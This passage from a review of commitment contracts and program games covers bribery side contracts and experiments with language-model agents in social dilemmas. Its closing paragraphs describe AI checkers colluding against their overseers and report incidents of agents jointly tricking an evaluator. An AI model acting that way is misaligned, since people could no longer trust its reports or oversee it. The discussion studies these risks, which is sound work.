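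Resilience isn't always desirable, though. If the running example were resilient, no contract could move the group away from universal defection. A group needs a funding contract that can change the dilemma and that later contracts can't alter.

### Paying members to leave

A side contract is a contract that someone posts to influence another game. A member or an outsider can use one to bribe members of a cooperative arrangement to abandon it. *Game Manipulators* (2023) examines outsiders who, purely for profit, offer players payments that depend on the game's outcome.

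How much a briber must pay depends on how many members the group can afford to lose. The following amounts are original calculations for the running example with five players, all of whom use the same quorum program:

| Other cooperators each program requires | Departures that end cooperation | Payoff of the last to leave, before and after | Bribe she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unanimity) | 1 | 5 → 2 | More than 3 |
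| 3 | 2 | 4 → 2 | More than 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 → 2 | More than 1 |

Anyone who leaves before the last person gains 1 by free riding, so they need no bribe. A looser quorum is therefore cheaper to break, even though more people have to leave. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) finds a similar division among the participants who run a blockchain. Those too small to make an attack succeed alone accept any positive bribe, while those large enough to do so want substantially more than they expect to lose.

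Cheap bribes can also break unanimity. Suppose a side contract offers 3.1 to a member who leaves alone, but only 0.1 each if several leave. A member who expects the others to stay gets 5.1 by leaving and 5 by staying. If she expects someone else to leave, cooperation will end anyway, and she gets 2.1 by leaving and 2 by staying. Leaving is better in both cases, so all five leave and the briber pays 0.5 in total. The side contract is the reverse of Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract.

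*Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) describes a bribery contract that is in effect an assurance contract for defecting. Members follow the briber's instructions only if enough of them have joined, and otherwise continue as before. They also leave deposits large enough that no member gains by disobeying.

A contribution contract gains some protection from bribery once it locks in everyone's deposits, because members can no longer be bribed to withhold them. The briber has to reach members before then, so a long campaign that allows withdrawals gives her more opportunity than a short one that doesn't.

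### Contracts in use

The best-known warning about smart contracts is The DAO, a venture capital fund that many people had paid into and that was run by a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a gap between what the code was meant to do and what it did, and drained about $60 million. The contract had run exactly as written, but enough of Ethereum's community found the result unacceptable that they changed the shared record to undo the damage. Those who objected kept the old version going as Ethereum Classic.

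Sun and colleagues report that commitment devices of this kind already coordinate automated traders with millions to billions of dollars at stake, and mention an exploit that cost $20 million. This shows that the technology works when large sums are involved, but those traders are pursuing private profit, not funding a public good.

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on groups that fund public goods through such contracts. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) sketch an implementation but do not deploy it. Aronoff and Townsend (2025), in *A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in an Intermediated Repo Trade*, propose a contract for two dealers who arrange short-term loans. Each dealer privately reports her clients' demand and the smallest margin she will accept. The contract then picks the most profitable trade that satisfies both, which prevents a collapse to no trade. Aronoff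 and Townsend consider the contract suitable for real use, but it coordinates two parties rather than a large group.

Work on bribery is closer to practice. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) implements and evaluates three contracts that pay Ethereum's operators to break its rules, and reports that the attacks are surprisingly cheap. The blockchain can often verify that an operator has done what the briber asked, so the act and the payment can happen together and neither side has to trust the other.

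## Experiments with AI agents that make conditional commitments

Theorists have mostly designed conditional programs by hand. AI systems can now write such programs or negotiate agreements themselves, and researchers have begun to measure whether doing so leads the systems to cooperate. Most of these experiments use large language models, which produce text and code in response to written instructions.

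### Three players and a mediator of their own design

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, one of them a three-player public goods game. In that game, each cooperator gives 0.5 to every player, including herself, and each defector keeps 1. These payoffs are half those of the running example with n = 3. Everyone gets 1.5 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points, and nearly every combination of models played three times.

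Five of the six models almost always defected when they had no way to commit. GPT-4o, the oldest, was the exception, but it still free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four changes to the games. Players could meet the same partners repeatedly, or meet new partners whose past actions they could look up. They could also delegate their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that set payments between players based on their actions.

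The mediator and the contract come closest to conditional programs. Each model proposes one, the models vote, and they then play with the winner. The mediator's plan is public and depends on how many players delegate, like a quorum rule. A contract could, for example, make each defector pay 0.3 to each of the other two players. A player who defects gains 0.5 but would pay 0.6, leaving her 0.1 worse off.

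In the table, 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column comes from a simulated population that starts with equal shares of the six models and shifts towards those that earn more.

| Change to the game | Average score, equal shares | Average score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with their partners' histories too | 0.23 | – |
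| New partners, with only their own histories | 0.32 | – |
| Same partners repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The margins of error are wide (±0.14 for repetition and ±0.08 for the mediator), so the order of those two is uncertain. In theory, each change can sustain full cooperation, although universal defection also remains an equilibrium. The differences therefore reflect how well the models use the options available to them. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with a mediator, compared with about 0.87 for the best model. It sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". If a mediator requires all three players to delegate, one player who chooses at random can end cooperation for the other two.

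These averages provide little information about groups in particular, because three of the four games have only two players. Tewolde and colleagues report that the public goods game was harder for the models, which had to deal with several others at once. When players met new partners each round, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode in the first round at least half the time. The game is also a poor test of joint deviation, because a unanimity rule already protects full cooperation against joint deviation in the running example.

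### Strategies written for groups of up to 256

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups. They asked three small language models, from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. They asked for some strategies that put the group first and others that were selfish. Each model wrote 512 programs of each kind for each of three games.

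In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares them equally. In the threshold game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the commons game, a shared stock regrows after each harvest, but if everyone defects in the first round, they destroy it permanently.

The programs play 20 rounds and observe only how many players cooperated in earlier rounds. They can't read each other's code or tell who defected, so in effect they are quorum programs that respond to past actions.

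Willis and colleagues ran every program on all possible histories of a short four-player game, which shows how many other players must cooperate before each program does. In the public goods game, Gemini's group-minded programs were closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three others did so in the previous round. Those from Claude and GPT were closer to a rule that requires just one other cooperator. People who give the same cooperative instruction to different models may therefore get programs that cooperate under different conditions.

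Lenient rules let some players free ride. In groups that mixed one model's group-minded and selfish programs, total payoffs for Claude and GPT collapsed when the group-minded share was around 40%. This suggests that the group-minded programs keep cooperating as long as a sizeable minority of the group cooperates. If players in a group of 64 kept cooperating until only 40% of the group still did, 38 players could defect before anyone responded.

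To find out which programs people would end up using, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and the type of instruction of someone who earned more. The table shows the average result at the end of 100 simulations, with total payoffs on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%):

| Game | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
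|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only group-minded programs. Those groups earn a lot, and others copy them. If half the users are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely group-minded, but a group of 64 practically never will be.

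In the public goods game, the way the experiment scales payoffs is another reason. The experiment doubles contributions whatever the group's size, so a player gets back half of what she gives in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Cancelling a defector's gain for a round takes one player who defects in response in the smaller group, but 31 in the larger one. The drop from 65% to 4% therefore reflects both the larger number of players and a much weaker incentive to contribute. In the running example, by contrast, one retaliator is enough in a group of any size.

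The group-minded programs have a different weakness in the threshold game, where they contribute too often. The total payoff is highest when exactly half the players contribute, but GPT's programs contributed in 91% of the histories. When a group has more contributors than it needs, a selfish program can defect without endangering the benefit, so it earns more and spreads.

In the commons game, the programs seem to have responded mainly to the remaining stock rather than to what other players did. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four regardless of the mix, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half the possible gain even when all were group-minded.

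The outcomes also depended on how strongly users favoured successful programs, but larger groups remained at greater risk in all the variations that Willis and colleagues tried. They used small models with little time to reason, so stronger models might write better strategies. The experiment didn't test whether letting the agents read each other's code would have helped.

### Agents that learn when to commit

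Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, train agents by trial and error instead of asking a language model for a strategy. Each round of their game has three stages:

1. Each agent announces what it proposes to do.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, they all act as proposed. If anyone refuses, they all choose freely.

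An agent learns separate policies for what to propose, when to commit and how to act if the plan fails, and it does not have to reveal any code. Its training accounts for how its proposals affect the other agents' willingness to commit. The agent either calculates this effect from their actual decision rules or estimates it. Zhu and colleagues report that their agents learned faster and earned more than agents trained independently, agents that could sign contracts to transfer rewards, and agents with a mediator.

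They prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a player has no reason to accept a plan in which only she cooperates, because she would do better if both defected. Larger groups are less well protected against free riding. In an original calculation for the running example, one agent in a group of five proposes to defect and the others propose to cooperate. The four cooperators get 4 each if they commit, but only 2 each if the plan fails and everyone defects. If they accept any plan that beats universal defection, the free rider gets 6, and each cooperator would rather have been the one to propose defecting.

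The four could refuse every plan except full cooperation. But carrying out that threat lowers each one's payoff by 2, and agents that learn from their own payoffs may stop refusing. Requiring everyone's consent also makes the arrangement as sensitive to mistakes as a unanimity rule.

### Reading code in pairs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, study a setting closer to a program game. They had a language model write pairs of programs that received each other's source code. After every ten rounds, the model could read the opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The programs played two games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players moved around a grid and could take coins at each other's expense.

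Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoffs, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. In simulated populations playing the prisoner's dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive type could take over. In the coin game, the simple payoff maximisers always took over. The first versions of the programs analysed their opponent's code the most, and later versions relied increasingly on the history of play. The main experiments varied the agents' goals but not whether they could read each other's code, so they don't show how much reading the code helped.

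Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested how well models understand such programs. They gave each model the code of 239 strategies and asked it to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% to 88% of the time, depending on how many names in the code the researchers disguised. Current models probably do better, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of players to judge. At 88% accuracy, a player judging four others gets all four right only about 60% of the time if the errors are independent.

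In Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to respond as well as possible to the other players' code, using the resulting payoffs and automatic tests of the code as feedback. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative task on a grid, but these test whether players can coordinate, not whether they resist free riding. A program that always gives the best response would itself free-ride whenever the quorum could be met without it.

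Two-player experiments can't resolve the problems specific to groups. With only one opponent, it is always clear who defected first, there is no quorum to choose, and no third player suffers if two deviate together.

### How much agents need to know

Duclaux and colleagues measured the effect of transparency directly, using their main set of eight programs in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Each program receives the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs, but not the opponent's code. It cooperates if its opponent is likely enough to be a program it would cooperate with, and the probability it requires is called its level of caution.

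Transparency runs from 0, where the list reveals nothing about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent's program exactly. The information comes from how similar programs are in either behaviour or code. With information about behaviour and a required probability of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Cooperation needed a transparency of 0.14 when the required probability was 50% (0.07 with information about code), and full transparency when it was 100%.

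The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about a few pairs of programs whose behaviour nobody has been able to determine. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but full cooperation no longer began at a single point.

The content of the information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the programs can sustain only the equilibria of the original game. For example, testing a program on sample cases reveals too little if the program can recognise a test, and simulation has the same weakness.

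Groups would probably need more transparency than pairs, unless they accept a quorum. Suppose a player in a group of five is 80% sure that each of the other four will cooperate, independently. She is then only 41% sure that all four will cooperate, but 82% sure that at least three will. A program that requires 80% confidence would therefore defect if it needed all four to cooperate, but cooperate if it needed only three.

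More cooperation between AI agents isn't always desirable. Developers sometimes have one AI system check another's work, or have two systems argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. If each system would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore see a case for controlling what such systems can learn about each other.

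They also cite reports on recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Collusion in a larger group might be more fragile, since a single report could expose the whole group, but experiments with two programs can't test that.
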